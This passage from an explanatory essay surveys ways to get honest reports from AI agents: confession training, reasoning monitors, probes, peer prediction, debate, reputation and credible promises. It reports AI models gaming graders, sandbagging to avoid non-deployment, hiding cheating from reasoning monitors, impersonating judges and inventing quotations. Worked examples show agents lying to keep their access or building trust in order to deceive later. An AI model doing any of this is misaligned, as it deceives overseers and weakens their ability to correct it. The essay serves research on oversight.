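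| | Confessed | Did not confess |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 39.2% | 2.9% |
| Did not hallucinate | 11.0% | 42.2% |

These four outcomes cover 95.3% of cases. Within them, the model confessed to 93% of its hallucinations. It also confessed to a hallucination in 21% of the cases where there was none, and about one in five of its confessions was unfounded. OpenAI attributes most errors in confessions to honest confusion. But a judge that accepts false admissions too easily would also reward them, so a developer should check how often the judge accepts them.

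The method also worked when the model didn't write out any reasoning before its answer. OpenAI describes its experiments as small and the results as initial evidence.

### A weak judge and a word count

One experiment tested whether a model would learn to deceive the confession judge as well as the grader. The researchers used the same weak language model in both roles. The tasks set a word count for each sentence of a text, and the weak model was bad at counting.

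In one task, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote in its private reasoning that exact counts would be hard to guarantee. It then wrote sentences of other lengths and put "(12)" or "(18)" after each one. During training, the model learned tricks like this, and the grader became worse at detecting broken word limits.

The confessions became more accurate over the same period. By the end, the model confessed in nearly 100% of cases where it had broken the limits. Its confession about the chef's letter said that the first sentence did not appear to have 12 words, despite the label.

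Barak and colleagues think the weak judge could reward honest confessions because a fault is easier to check once someone has pointed it out. The result supports their argument, but the case is a favourable one because anyone can count the words in a given sentence. It would be harder for a judge to confirm an admission that, say, a program's design will fail under heavy use.

### What confessions leave out

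Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a newer, somewhat improved version of the training. They had another model sort each confession into one of five categories:

- It said that the misbehaviour had caused the answer to break a specific instruction.
- It mentioned the misbehaviour elsewhere, without saying that it had broken an instruction.
- It said that the model was unsure whether the misbehaviour had happened.
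- It did not mention the misbehaviour.
- It denied the misbehaviour.

Training made little difference when the model had behaved well, because even the untrained model mostly said so or didn't mention it. When the model had misbehaved, training produced many more confessions of the first kind and fewer expressions of uncertainty.

The sandbagging evaluation was an exception. Sandbagging means deliberately performing below one's ability, and in this test the model read that developers would not deploy it if it scored above 50%. After training, fewer of its confessions fell into the first category. Barak and colleagues read the cases and found that most were borderline, because the model admitted to submitting wrong answers but did not say it had done so to stay under 50%.

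The model left out its motive, which matters a great deal to an overseer because the wrong answers alone look like a lack of ability. We would expect this omission from the payoff argument, since a judge can verify a wrong answer more easily than the reason for it. The evaluation does not show whether the model left out its motive because it was harder to verify.

OpenAI reports that almost all failures to confess occurred when the instructions were ambiguous or the model had not noticed its mistake. Such a confession is honest but inaccurate. For example, the agent whose routine silently discarded every database command could not have confessed to the fault before discovering it.

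Models also seem to have little information about their general tendencies. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared models' questionnaire answers about themselves with human ratings of their behaviour and found an average correlation of only 0.09. The human raters and an AI judge largely agreed about which models were more guarded, meaning more cautious, but the models' own answers about guardedness correlated at −0.14 with the human ratings.

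Special training can help a model report its own unusual behaviours. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) trained an add-on to do this, though the researchers had planted most of the behaviours. The add-on's hit rate averaged 0.66 across eight settings, compared with 0.39 for another method. Confessing is easier than describing such behaviours because it concerns a single answer that the model can still read. A developer will therefore probably learn more by asking "Did you edit any test files?" than by asking "Do you tend to cheat?"

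The questions also limit what a confession can reveal. Barak and colleagues note that a model may answer everything on the form honestly without revealing a problem that nobody thought to ask about. They consider confessions a supplement to the model's written reasoning, which follows no fixed form. In tests of whether a monitor could detect the influence of a hint or a bias, one reading confessions often did worse than one reading the reasoning, though confessions improved the results in some cases.

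### When developers penalise candour

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, and this text often reveals an intention to cheat, even though nobody asked for the admission. If training does not score the reasoning, a model loses no reward by making these admissions.

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) found that penalising a model for reasoning about cheating reduced its cheating, but with enough training the model continued to cheat without mentioning it.

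Google has since found the same effect in one of its own training runs. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a penalty for shortcuts that Google accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. The details are in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), and Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the main passage. It concerns a small run that was not part of any production model. Over the course of training:

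- The frequency of terms related to cheating in the model's reasoning fell by 61%.
- Features of its solutions that are associated with cheating rose by 26%.
- The share of cheats that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

A developer who looked only at the reasoning would have concluded that cheating had fallen by more than half, when it had probably increased. If the model cheated 100 times at the start and its cheating rose in line with the suspicious features, it would have cheated 126 times by the end. The cheats it didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80.

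In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, terms related to cheating stayed about as common throughout. This suggests that the penalty caused the drop. Google cites the incident as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

Other companies have made similar mistakes with less obvious effects. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic exposed Claude Mythos Preview's reasoning to the reward in about 8% of training episodes. OpenAI found that some of its graders had also been reading models' reasoning. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of attempts.

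OpenAI found no measurable harm. The graders gave similar scores with and without the reasoning, and a measure of how much monitors could learn from the models' reasoning stayed about the same. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agrees, but points out that these measurements could miss the loss of a rare kind of admission. If a model mentions a desire for power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader lowers its score only in those, the model could learn to stop mentioning it while the overall measurements barely change. The reviewer puts the chance of this kind of suppression at perhaps 3%.

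These results are compatible with Google's. A grader that can read an admission discourages it only if the admission lowers the score. OpenAI's graders seem to have given the reasoning little weight, whereas Google's penalty targeted the shortcuts that the reasoning described.

### Penalties based on self-reports

A developer might hope to penalise a model for cheating without giving it a reason to hide the evidence. *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares several detectors that could supply such a penalty. One, a self-report probe, shows the model its finished program, adds the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and fills in the answer "Yes". It then uses the model's internal activity at the end of that answer to estimate whether the model cheated.

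They used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model, on programming problems. They told it in the prompt that printing the expected outputs for the example inputs would count as success, because the model rarely cheated without this encouragement. The reward was 1 for passing the visible tests or 0 for failing them, minus the probe's estimate (between 0 and 1) times a penalty weight. The table shows the results on new problems after training with some incorrect tests, which only a shortcut could pass.

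| Penalty weight | Reward for a passing cheat that the probe is certain about | Share of passing attempts that cheated | Share of all attempts that passed honestly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 81.6% | 8.2% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 52.5% | 17.3% |
| 1 | 0 | 38.8% | 20.7% |
| 10 | −9 | 4.4% | 28.5% |

An honest failure earns 0 if the probe correctly clears it. As with the audits described earlier, a detected cheat must earn less than an honest failure, which here requires a weight above 1. In longer runs with a weight of 1, about 51% of passing attempts were cheats, while a weight of 10 kept cheating near zero.

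Google's experience doesn't contradict this, even though a strong penalty reduced cheating and the probe still worked, because the model did not choose its self-report. The researchers supplied the word "Yes" themselves and penalised what they found in the model's internal activity, so the model could not escape the penalty by writing something else.

Jiang and colleagues also tried a penalty based on a detector that looked only at which words and symbols appeared in the model's code. The model learned to evade it by cheating in programs with few comments, which are notes that have no effect on what a program does. The detector then missed 339 of 344 cheats, and cheating returned to 46% of passing attempts in training. A penalty based on structural features of the code remained effective throughout the experiment, so some text-based detectors are harder to evade than others.

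A model can leave out an admission as easily as a comment, so developers who want to penalise cheating during training should base the penalty on evidence the model cannot simply omit. Jiang and colleagues warn that stronger models or much longer training could defeat even an internal probe.

### When people act on a confession

Confession training keeps an admission from affecting the reward for the answer. But developers want admissions so that they can act on them, and acting on them may restore the link between admission and reward.

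The link returns most directly if developers use confessions to withhold reward from the answers. The agent then loses 8 by admitting its shortcut, as it did under the combined reward. ML Safety Newsletter warns that such training favours both models that behave well and admit their faults and models that misbehave and hide it.

Developers can also use a confession to repair the faulty test that the model exploited. This doesn't change the model's reward for the original answer, but it still selects for shortcuts that the model doesn't confess. If a model has two shortcuts and confesses to only one, the developers close that one and training continues to reward the other. Baker and colleagues describe the same pressure when developers fix only the faults that a model's reasoning reveals. They consider it very slight and had found no evidence that it changed a model's behaviour.

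After training, a confession can determine what happens to an answer. VentureBeat's *The truth serum for AI* suggests automatically rejecting an answer or sending it to a person for review if the confession reports a violation. This doesn't change the model's parameters unless developers later train the model on which answers people accepted. It may still affect how an agent behaves if the agent wants its answers accepted and understands what a confession will lead to.

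For an agent that looks beyond the present reward, the cost of confessing includes any retraining, restriction or withdrawal that follows. Let D be the value that the agent places on avoiding such a response, and let a be the amount by which an admission raises the probability of the response. If the reward for the answer remains separate, honesty pays only if

h(v − f) > aD

Suppose h is 10, v is 0.9 and f is 0.5, so an honest confession earns 4 more than a lie on average. An agent that cares only about its present reward has a D of 0, so it confesses. Another agent values its continued access to a company's systems at 20. If confessing raises its chance of losing that access from 0 to 30%, its D is 6, which is more than the 4 it would gain by confessing, so it lies.

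Some trained models adjust their honesty to what they believe about rewards. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a summary of their work on OpenAI's o3, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found that the honesty of a version from late in training depended heavily on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty or finishing the task. They note that such a model might want the grader's approval for its own sake or as a way to avoid modification. The threat of retraining would give the model a reason to conceal its conduct from a judge that rewards honesty only if it wanted to avoid modification.

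A model that has acquired a habit of confessing might keep confessing even when it is penalised for it, at least until further training changes the habit. We cannot tell from OpenAI's results which kind of model its training produced, because that training never penalised admissions.

Developers can still act on confessions, provided they keep aD small. They can respond no more harshly to misconduct that the agent admits than to the same misconduct found by other means, although this works only if the agent believes that they will. They can also carry out independent audits. If audits would lead to the second agent losing its access in 25% of cases even without an admission, and an admission raises this to 30%, then a is only 0.05. The agent's expected loss from confessing falls from 6 to 1, so honesty again serves its objective better. Audits also find some of the shortcuts that the model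 doesn't disclose, so developers can repair those too.

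## Use other informants and repeated dealings

Audits, certificates and confessions all need somebody who can confirm what the agent says, and for some claims nobody can, at least when the report arrives. Suppose a developer asks a coding agent whether a weakness in a program's design will make it hard to extend. No test settles the question, and the developer can't judge the design. But the developer can ask other agents the same question, or make the agent's future depend on whether its reports turn out to be true.

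### Score reports against each other

Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed peer prediction in 2005. Under this method, several people answer the same question, and each is paid according to how well their report predicts somebody else's.

Suppose half of all designs have a serious weakness, and two agents review each design separately. Each agent has a 40% chance of noticing a weakness that exists and never sees one that doesn't. An agent that notices a weakness therefore thinks there is a 40% chance the other agent noticed it too. An agent that notices nothing still thinks there is a 37.5% chance the design is weak, so it puts the chance that the other agent noticed a weakness at 0.375 × 0.4 = 15%.

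Rewarding the agents for agreeing would not work, because an agent that noticed a weakness would expect the other to say "sound" 60% of the time, and so would say "sound" too. Peer prediction instead turns each report into a forecast of the other agent's report. If an agent says "weak", the developer records a 40% forecast that the other will say "weak". If it says "sound", the developer records 15%. The developer then scores the forecast with the quadratic rule. The table shows the agent's expected loss if the other agent is honest.

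| What the agent noticed | Loss if it says "weak" | Loss if it says "sound" |
|---|---|---|
| A weakness | 0.240 | 0.303 |
| Nothing | 0.190 | 0.128 |

Nobody ever finds out whether the design was weak, but honesty still gives the lower loss in both cases because only the honest report produces the forecast that the agent believes.

The incentive is small, though. An agent that always says "sound" without looking at the design loses 0.1625 on average, while an honest reviewer loses 0.15. The developer has to scale up the payments until this difference is worth more to the agent than the effort of reviewing.

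The developer also has to know the 40% and 15% figures. *Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Han, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that starts without this knowledge. It uses the agents' reports over many rounds to estimate how their observations are related, and reduces the payments as the estimates improve. The guarantee of honesty assumes that each agent cares only about its payment in the current round. An agent that looked further ahead might misreport early on to influence later payments.

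### When the informants agree on an empty answer

Honest reporting is an equilibrium, because each reviewer does best by being honest if the other is honest too. Always saying "sound" is another equilibrium. If both reviewers do this, each loses 0.0225, compared with 0.15 when both are honest, and a reviewer that reported a weakness instead would raise its own loss to 0.16. Two copies of the same model might settle on always saying "sound" without communicating, because they reason alike.

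*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) uses a version of peer prediction that can remove the advantage of empty answers. A separate model, the expert, estimates the probability of one participant's answer before and after seeing another participant's answer. The participant whose answer the expert saw earns the logarithm of the second estimate minus the logarithm of the first. In the design example, honest reviewers earn about 0.028 each on average. If both always say "sound" and the expert knows this, they earn nothing, because the expert could already predict their answers.

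One theorem is that if the participants and experts all start with the same beliefs about how answers are related, honesty is an equilibrium and no other equilibrium gives any agent a higher payoff. If their beliefs differ, honesty is still approximately an equilibrium as long as the group is large and diverse enough.

However, the expert has to know how the participants are behaving. If it still expects honest reviews, two agents that always say "sound" earn about 0.061 each, more than twice what they would earn by being honest. The theorems cover only a participant that deceives alone, and Qiu and colleagues describe collusion as a problem for further research.

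Their experiments also favoured honesty. They trained an eight-billion-parameter model on 50,000 deceptive answers, then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores. This restored most of its lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 0.135 billion parameters. Training on the verdicts of a seven-billion-parameter judge worked less well. But the participants were four copies of one model, and the researchers had told only one of them to deceive.

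Informants can also swap the meanings of their answers. If every agent says "weak" for "sound" and "sound" for "weak", their reports contain as much information as before. *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025) proposes rewarding agents for the statistical information their answers give about each other's answers, and proves that swapped labels score as well as honest ones. A developer could detect a swap by including a few questions with known answers.

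### Reward answers that are surprisingly common

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, doesn't require the developer to know how the respondents' observations are related. Each respondent gives an answer and predicts how often the others will give each answer. An answer's score is the logarithm of the ratio of its actual share to its average predicted share, so it scores well if it is more common than the respondents expected. A second score rewards accurate predictions.

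Suppose many agents review a design with a weakness. The 40% who notice it answer "weak" and predict that 40% of the others will too, while the remaining 60% answer "sound" and predict that 15% will say "weak". The geometric mean of these predictions is about 22%. "Weak" is more common than predicted, so it scores 0.59, while "sound" scores −0.21. The correct answer scores higher even though most agents gave the other one.

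Honesty is an equilibrium under this rule when there are enough respondents. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, used the rule to train a model not to change its answers to suit a user's stated opinion. They sampled several answers to each true-or-false question from the same model, treated those samples as the respondents, and computed the reward without using the correct answers. Training reduced the rate at which the model changed its answer under pressure from 23% to 4%, and raised its accuracy under pressure from 80% to 93%.

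The theory of honest equilibria may not explain this success. A simpler rule that rewards rarer answers more, and requires no predictions, had a similar effect. A variant of the truth serum designed for small groups did not, although honesty is an equilibrium under that rule too. Mytsyk and colleagues suspect that the extra reward for rare answers reduces the model's tendency to agree with users. The method rewards answers that match the model's beliefs, so it cannot correct a mistake that all the samples share.

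Different informants may also share mistakes because they rely on the same evidence. Asking two agents that have read the same faulty log is no better than asking one. *Tell Me Why* (Srinivasan, Karger and colleagues, 2025) proposes asking experts for their reasons as well as their beliefs, so that a supervisor can avoid counting the same evidence twice. The more an expert's report improves the supervisor's forecast, the more the expert earns. Writing out reasons takes effort, so the supervisor must commit in advance to ignoring any report without them. The basic scheme needs an outcome to score the forecast against.

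### Let a second model attack the report

Reasons also give another model something to attack. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two models argue for different answers and a judge picks the winner. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the example of a model that writes a large change to a program and a critic that looks for flaws in it:

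1. The critic claims that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input.
2. The author traces the function step by step to show that the value is right.
3. The critic disputes one step, which calls a software library.
4. The author cites the library's documentation.
5. The critic replies that the live system runs a different version of the library.

The judge can now decide the debate by checking the version number, without understanding the rest of the program.

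Suppose a debate rewards the author only if its report survives the critic's best attack. If an honest report survives with probability h and a lie with probability l, honesty earns a higher expected reward when h > l. Debate therefore encourages honesty only if lies are easier to refute than honest reports.

A liar may be able to prevent this by hiding where the flaw is. Suppose a debater claims that a very large number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. The debater divides the smaller numbers into ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. Both debaters can quickly test that the number is not prime, so they know that at least one of these claims is false. To find out which, the critic would have to factor the number, which is impractical if it is large enough. The critic can only challenge a range at random, so it will usually pick a true claim. This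 is known as the obfuscated arguments problem.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues change the critic's task from finding the flaw to assigning a probability to each claim. The author then has to identify a probability that is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. If neither side can locate the flaw, the author cannot do this reliably and loses. But an honest author also loses if a small error in one part would make its argument fail. The critic's winning strategy can also depend on the author's, and the guarantee against dishonest authors holds only on average across questions.

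*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removes these last two limitations. The critic may either pick a claim to dispute or win by showing that the author's argument is too sensitive to small errors. Suppose a conclusion is true if most of the papers on a subject are sound and support it, and the author says that two-thirds of them do. If the conclusion is false, the author must have misdescribed at least a sixth of all the papers, so a critic that picks at random from the two-thirds has at least a 1 in 4 chance of finding one of these. If the author instead says that 50 papers out of 99 support the conclusion, a single false claim could reverse the result, so the critic can object to the argument without finding an error.

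Checking the disputed paper may itself require a debate, so the critic's overall chance of exposing a lie falls with each level. If the critic has a 1 in 4 chance at each of three levels, a single debate exposes a lie with probability 1/64, and about 190 repetitions give a 95% chance of catching it. If each claim rests on 99 others, checking everything would mean judging 970,299 claims at the lowest level. Li, Xun and colleagues prove that honesty is a dominant strategy for both debaters, meaning it is best whatever the other does. They also prove that no protocol that treats human judgement only as a source of answers can do substantially better. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) also concludes that a judge needs to inspect very little of a debate, even for complex tasks.

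These results assume that people judge the final claim correctly. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, object that debate also assumes one of the two models is truthful. A model whose only objective is to win has a reason to be truthful, but two models that both gain from the same lie might leave it unchallenged. In their alternative, a checker asks a single model a question, restores it to an earlier saved state and asks another, so the model cannot adapt its answers to earlier questions. This works only for computations whose result would stay the same if a small share of their steps were wrong, and it fails if the model can keep notes that the checker does not erase.

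### What debate experiments have found

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge by adding comments that impersonated it. These comments eventually appeared in almost all of its solutions, and its accuracy fell after peaking at 72.6%. With a critic, accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between that result and the peak without a critic.

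The critic also exploited the judge. It was rewarded for persuading the judge that the solution was wrong, and it learned to quibble over the wording of problems even when instructed to confirm correct solutions. Without a word limit, it won almost every debate by writing at length. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations. Letting the solver reply made the weakened judge more reliable, although the solver's replies also became more aggressive. A critic that maximises its chance of winning is also a fixed-objective optimiser, so its criticisms can be false, just like the report it attacks.

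Whether a critic helps also depends on what the judge does with the criticism. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested five pairs of models on programming and logic problems. In three pairs, the judge accepted wrong answers less often with a critic, by 7 to 10 percentage points. The critic in these pairs was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked what the critic said. Debate had no effect in the other two pairs, where the critic was no better than the judge and the judge checked less once a critic took part. A single criticism provided nearly all the benefit, so a developer may not need a long debate.

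Debate has improved human judges' accuracy, but not by enough to rely on. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar technology. About half the participants started with a false belief. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while questioning a single model that argued for one side did not raise it. When language models were the judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 78.9%.

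Style can also influence the verdict. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) gave 369 people debates about detective stories. In some debates, one side used techniques such as jargon, fallacies or extra length. These techniques moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether or not it was right. A shift of that size would cancel truth's advantage in Carro and colleagues' study, though the two studies used different questions.

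### Make future trust worth more than a lie

A developer who cannot check a claim today may discover later that it was false, and can then stop trusting the agent. Suppose each round in which the developer trusts the agent is worth v to it. A lie gains g once, but the developer discovers it before the next round and never trusts the agent again. The agent multiplies the value of anything one round later by d, which is between 0 and 1. The trust it would lose is worth dv + d²v + d³v and so on, which adds up to dv/(1 − d). Truth is therefore optimal when

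dv/(1 − d) ≥ g

If v is 1 and g is 5, d must be at least 5/6. We can also read d as the probability that the dealings continue for another round. At 5/6, the agent expects five more rounds, worth 1 each, which is just enough to make up for the 5 it could gain by lying.

The condition becomes stricter if the developer might never discover the lie. If the chance of discovery is only 50%, the expected loss halves and d must be at least 10/11. Delay has a similar effect. If d is 0.9 and the agent would lose the developer's trust at once, its loss is 9, so it tells the truth. If it would keep that trust for ten more rounds, the loss is worth only about 3.1 today, so it lies.

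Reputation also fails in a round that both sides know is the last. The agent has no future trust to lose, so it lies whenever that brings any gain. A developer who expects this will not trust the agent in the last round. The agent then has nothing to lose by lying in the round before, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round. An uncertain end date avoids this problem if the chance of continuing stays high enough.

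If an agent values only the current training episode, its d is 0 in dealings that span episodes. The left side of the condition is then 0, so the agent does better by telling any lie that raises its reward in the current episode. The developer could put several related jobs into one episode and reduce the reward for later jobs after a lie, but the last job would still need another incentive for honesty.

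Power can remove the incentive to report truthfully, as a last round does. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that people value a reputation for keeping promises because they expect to make more deals. A superintelligent AI that no longer needed people would lose nothing if they stopped trusting it.

### When an agent builds up trust in order to spend it

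In *A Theory of Credibility* (1985), Joel Sobel models a decision-maker who relies on an informant without knowing whether the informant is a friend, who wants the same things, or an enemy, who wants the opposite. An enemy may report accurately for some time to build trust, then eventually use that trust to mislead the decision-maker about something important.

Suppose a coding agent gains 1 by lying about a small job and 50 by lying about a large job ten rounds later. If d is 0.9, the later lie is worth about 17 today. The agent therefore reports honestly on all the small jobs so that the developer will believe it about the large one.

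A good record is evidence of a friend only if an enemy might have lied, which is why the agent's 950 true reports were no evidence of its honesty. Suppose the developer initially thinks a friend and an enemy are equally likely. If an enemy would have lied half the time on each small job, three honest reports raise the probability of a friend to 8/9. If an enemy would have saved its lie for the large job, the probability stays at 1/2. A record from small jobs is therefore a poor reason to stop checking large ones. A scheming AI can follow the same pattern by working honestly under oversight and saving its deception for later.

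### Make promises that the agent can believe

A developer can also promise something in return for a truthful report, such as computing time or money for a cause the agent favours. These promises matter for agents that care about what happens after the current episode. If telling the truth costs the agent g, the promised payment is worth R to it and it thinks the developer will pay with probability t, truth pays when

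tR ≥ g

Suppose admitting a fault lowers the agent's utility by 8, and the developer promises a payment that would raise it by 20. The offer makes up for the loss only if the agent thinks it has at least a 40% chance of being paid. If the agent thinks that nine out of ten such offers are tests and nobody will pay, the promised payment must be worth at least 80.

Agents have good reason to doubt such promises, because developers often test models in invented situations and control much of what they see and remember. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* makes three proposals for AI companies:

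- **No deception about deals.** A company would not lie to its models about the kinds of deals it may want to make honestly. It would also avoid testing them with fake offers that closely resemble such deals.
- **An honesty string.** A company would choose a particular piece of text and never lie to a model when that text is present. It would normally filter the text out of users' messages, so that users could not misuse it.
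- **Compensation.** If a model harmed its own interests by helping people, the company would try to make up for the harm later, especially if somebody had deceived the model.

Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* turns these ideas into rules for a company. It replaces the string with a pair of tags around statements that the company guarantees are not intentional lies. Only designated staff could use the tags, and an officer would review every known use each quarter and publish a report on compliance. The company would train its models to recognise the tags and would keep the weights of deployed models so that it could compensate those models later.

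One objection is that a ban on fake offers would limit research, since researchers learn how models behave by placing them in many invented situations, and the ban would rule out some of these. Redwood Research considers this limit acceptable because the ban would cover a narrow set of situations. The honesty string would restrict research less, since researchers can leave it out of their experiments.

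A model may also doubt that the policy is real, because the company chooses the training data that describes it. Forethought hopes that advanced models will be able to tell genuine public discussion of the policy from invented discussion, or will think a company is unlikely to fake it. But if researchers can convince a model in an experiment that a different honesty policy applies, a model that knows this may distrust the real policy. The draft also allows some models to encounter false statements inside the tags during safety testing, provided the company has trained them not to rely on the tags. Publishing the tags would give models more evidence that the policy exists, but would also make the tags easier for outsiders to misuse.

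A promise can reward a false report even when the agent believes the promise. If a company pays models for admitting that their goals conflict with its own, a model without such goals can earn the payment by inventing them. Redwood Research says these claims should ideally come with evidence that people can evaluate. This is the same requirement as for a certificate, so promises cannot fully replace checking.

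*AIs Won't Keep Their Promises* raises the opposite concern, that an AI would break its side of a bargain once it became powerful enough. This is a strong objection to giving an AI power in return for a promise of good behaviour, but it matters less when a company buys a report, because the company can examine the evidence before it pays. The agent then bears the risk that the company will not pay.

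The company's own reputation can reduce that risk. A company that expects to make many deals with later models loses their trust if it breaks a promise to an earlier one, so the condition for honest reporting also applies to the company. This works only if later models know about the broken promise. Forethought's draft would therefore require the company to include in training data, where practical, internal records of how it had used the tags, and would forbid it to filter out examples of violations.

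## Test whether a trained model lies when lying pays

Payments, checks and promises influence only an agent that considers them when deciding what to report. But training may have given a model a rule or habit of telling the truth, so that it admits to a failing test even when it expects nobody to check and a lie would earn more. This possibility is the main reply to the argument that an optimiser lies whenever lying serves its objective better.

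### Honesty as a goal, a rule or a habit

Take the coding agent that earns 10 for "done" and 2 for "failed". Its program has failed and nobody will check. It might still be honest for different reasons, and they break down under different conditions:

- If honesty is one of its goals, the agent still compares payoffs, but its objective gives some value w to telling the truth. Reporting "failed" is worth 2 + w, so it tells the truth only if w is more than 8. If the payment for "done" rises to 100, w has to be more than 98.
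- If honesty is a rule, the agent discards every report it believes false and picks the best of the rest. The payment for "done" then makes no difference. But the rule covers only what the agent counts as false, so it may still choose a vague report that leaves the failure out.
- If honesty is a habit, the agent compares nothing. It reports failures because training made such reports common in similar situations, and it may behave differently in an unfamiliar one.

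Developers try to train honesty as a trait. Anthropic, for example, publishes a constitution describing the character it wants its model Claude to have, which includes honesty. Turner's argument that reward shapes a model without becoming its goal explains how this could work. If reward strengthens whatever patterns of thought led to it, a model rewarded for honest reports in many situations could become honest without ever wanting reward. Training can instil a habit of overstating success in the same way.

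### Rank truth above the task

A developer who wants honesty as a goal has to make w large enough to outweigh anything a lie could gain. Ordinary training on human feedback combines its standards into one score, so a big enough gain on the task can outweigh the penalty for lying. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* proposes scoring the standards separately and ranking them. The agent maximises a weighted sum of five scores, in descending order of weight: deferring to people, keeping its off switch usable, truthfulness, avoiding irreversible effects, and success at the task.

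The truthfulness score is +1 if every message is true and −1 if any message is false, so a lie costs the agent twice the weight on truthfulness. If the task score always lies between −B and B, the weights must satisfy

α₃ > α₄/2 + Bα₅

where α₃ is the weight on truthfulness, α₄ the weight on avoiding irreversible effects and α₅ the weight on the task. Suppose B is 10 and the three weights are 22, 21 and 1. A lie then costs 44. At best it could improve the score for irreversible effects by 1, which is worth 21, and the task score by 20, which is worth 20. The total gain of 41 is less than the cost, so the agent never gains by lying. The method relies on the limit B, because no fixed weight could outweigh an unlimited gain.

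This definition of truthfulness does not penalise silence. An agent that says nothing about a failed program has sent no false message, so it scores +1. The definition can even discourage an honest best guess. If the agent is 95% sure that its program works, saying so scores 0.9 on average, while silence scores 1. With a weight of 22 on truthfulness, speaking lowers the agent's average reward by 2.2, so it stays silent unless speaking raises its average task reward by more than that.

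The paper also covers systems that learn these scores from data, and proves that violations stay rare if the errors in learning are small. Somebody still has to judge which messages are true to train the truthfulness score. If the judges make predictable mistakes, the agent puts a very high weight on saying what the judges believe. The paper states that its design moves the risk to errors in evaluation.

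### Whether a trained aversion to deceit would last

Suppose training penalises a model for planning to mislead people until it stops making such plans. Critics of this approach doubt that the aversion would last as the model became more capable. The model would still have its original reason to mislead people, just as it would if the objective included a penalty for deception, and a more capable model is better at finding indirect ways to act on that reason.

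A coding agent with a strong aversion to hiding failures might notice that developers send some of its reports back for more work. It treats the delays as a scheduling problem and looks for features of past reports that predict a delay. It finds that failed tests predict delays when they appear near the top of a report, but not when they appear in a long appendix, so it moves its test results to the appendix. The agent never considered misleading anyone, so nothing triggered its aversion, but developers now overlook its failures. Further training cannot easily prevent this, because the agent is useful partly because it finds patterns and looks at problems from new angles.

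The model's aversion to deception might be broader than this. A model that understands deception as causing a false belief could check all its plans for that effect, including the ones it reached indirectly, just as it checks whether a change would break another program. Even if it sometimes got around its aversion, people also find ways around their scruples, and most institutions still work. But both arguments for optimism assume that the model, or somebody watching it, would recognise deception in an unfamiliar form.

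The argument is a thought experiment about future systems, and it does not show how soon a trained aversion to lying would fail. It does give developers a reason to ensure that an agent gains nothing by misleading people, even when it seems honest by nature. That way, a cleverer agent would not find an advantage in lying.

### Change what the model believes about reward

A model that is honest by habit gives the same reports as one that is honest for reward, as long as honesty earns the reward. To tell them apart, a developer has to make the two motives conflict. Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research do this by changing what a model believes its grader rewards.

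The obvious way to change this belief is to describe the reward in the prompt. But in the cheap-talk benchmark, telling models to maximise their payoff barely changed their messages, and a capable model may disbelieve such a description or take it for a test. The team instead used synthetic document fine-tuning, which gives a model a belief by training it on invented documents:

1. The researchers describe a world in which, for instance, OpenAI's grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership insists on honesty.
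2. A language model turns the description into thousands of documents, such as internal memos, news articles and academic papers.
3. The researchers train a copy of the model under test to predict the text of these documents.
4. They train a second copy on documents in which the grader wants honesty and the leadership wants the task finished.
5. They give both copies the same task and compare what they do.

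The documents describe only what the grader and the leadership want, not how AI models behave, so the copies have no example to imitate.

The team gave the grader and the leadership opposite wishes so that a model could not please both. Changing beliefs about one authority at a time had failed. In an early trial, the team taught a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership that EU law favoured a certain coding style. The model adopted the style because it concluded that the leadership would want to comply with EU law, not because it cared about EU law itself.

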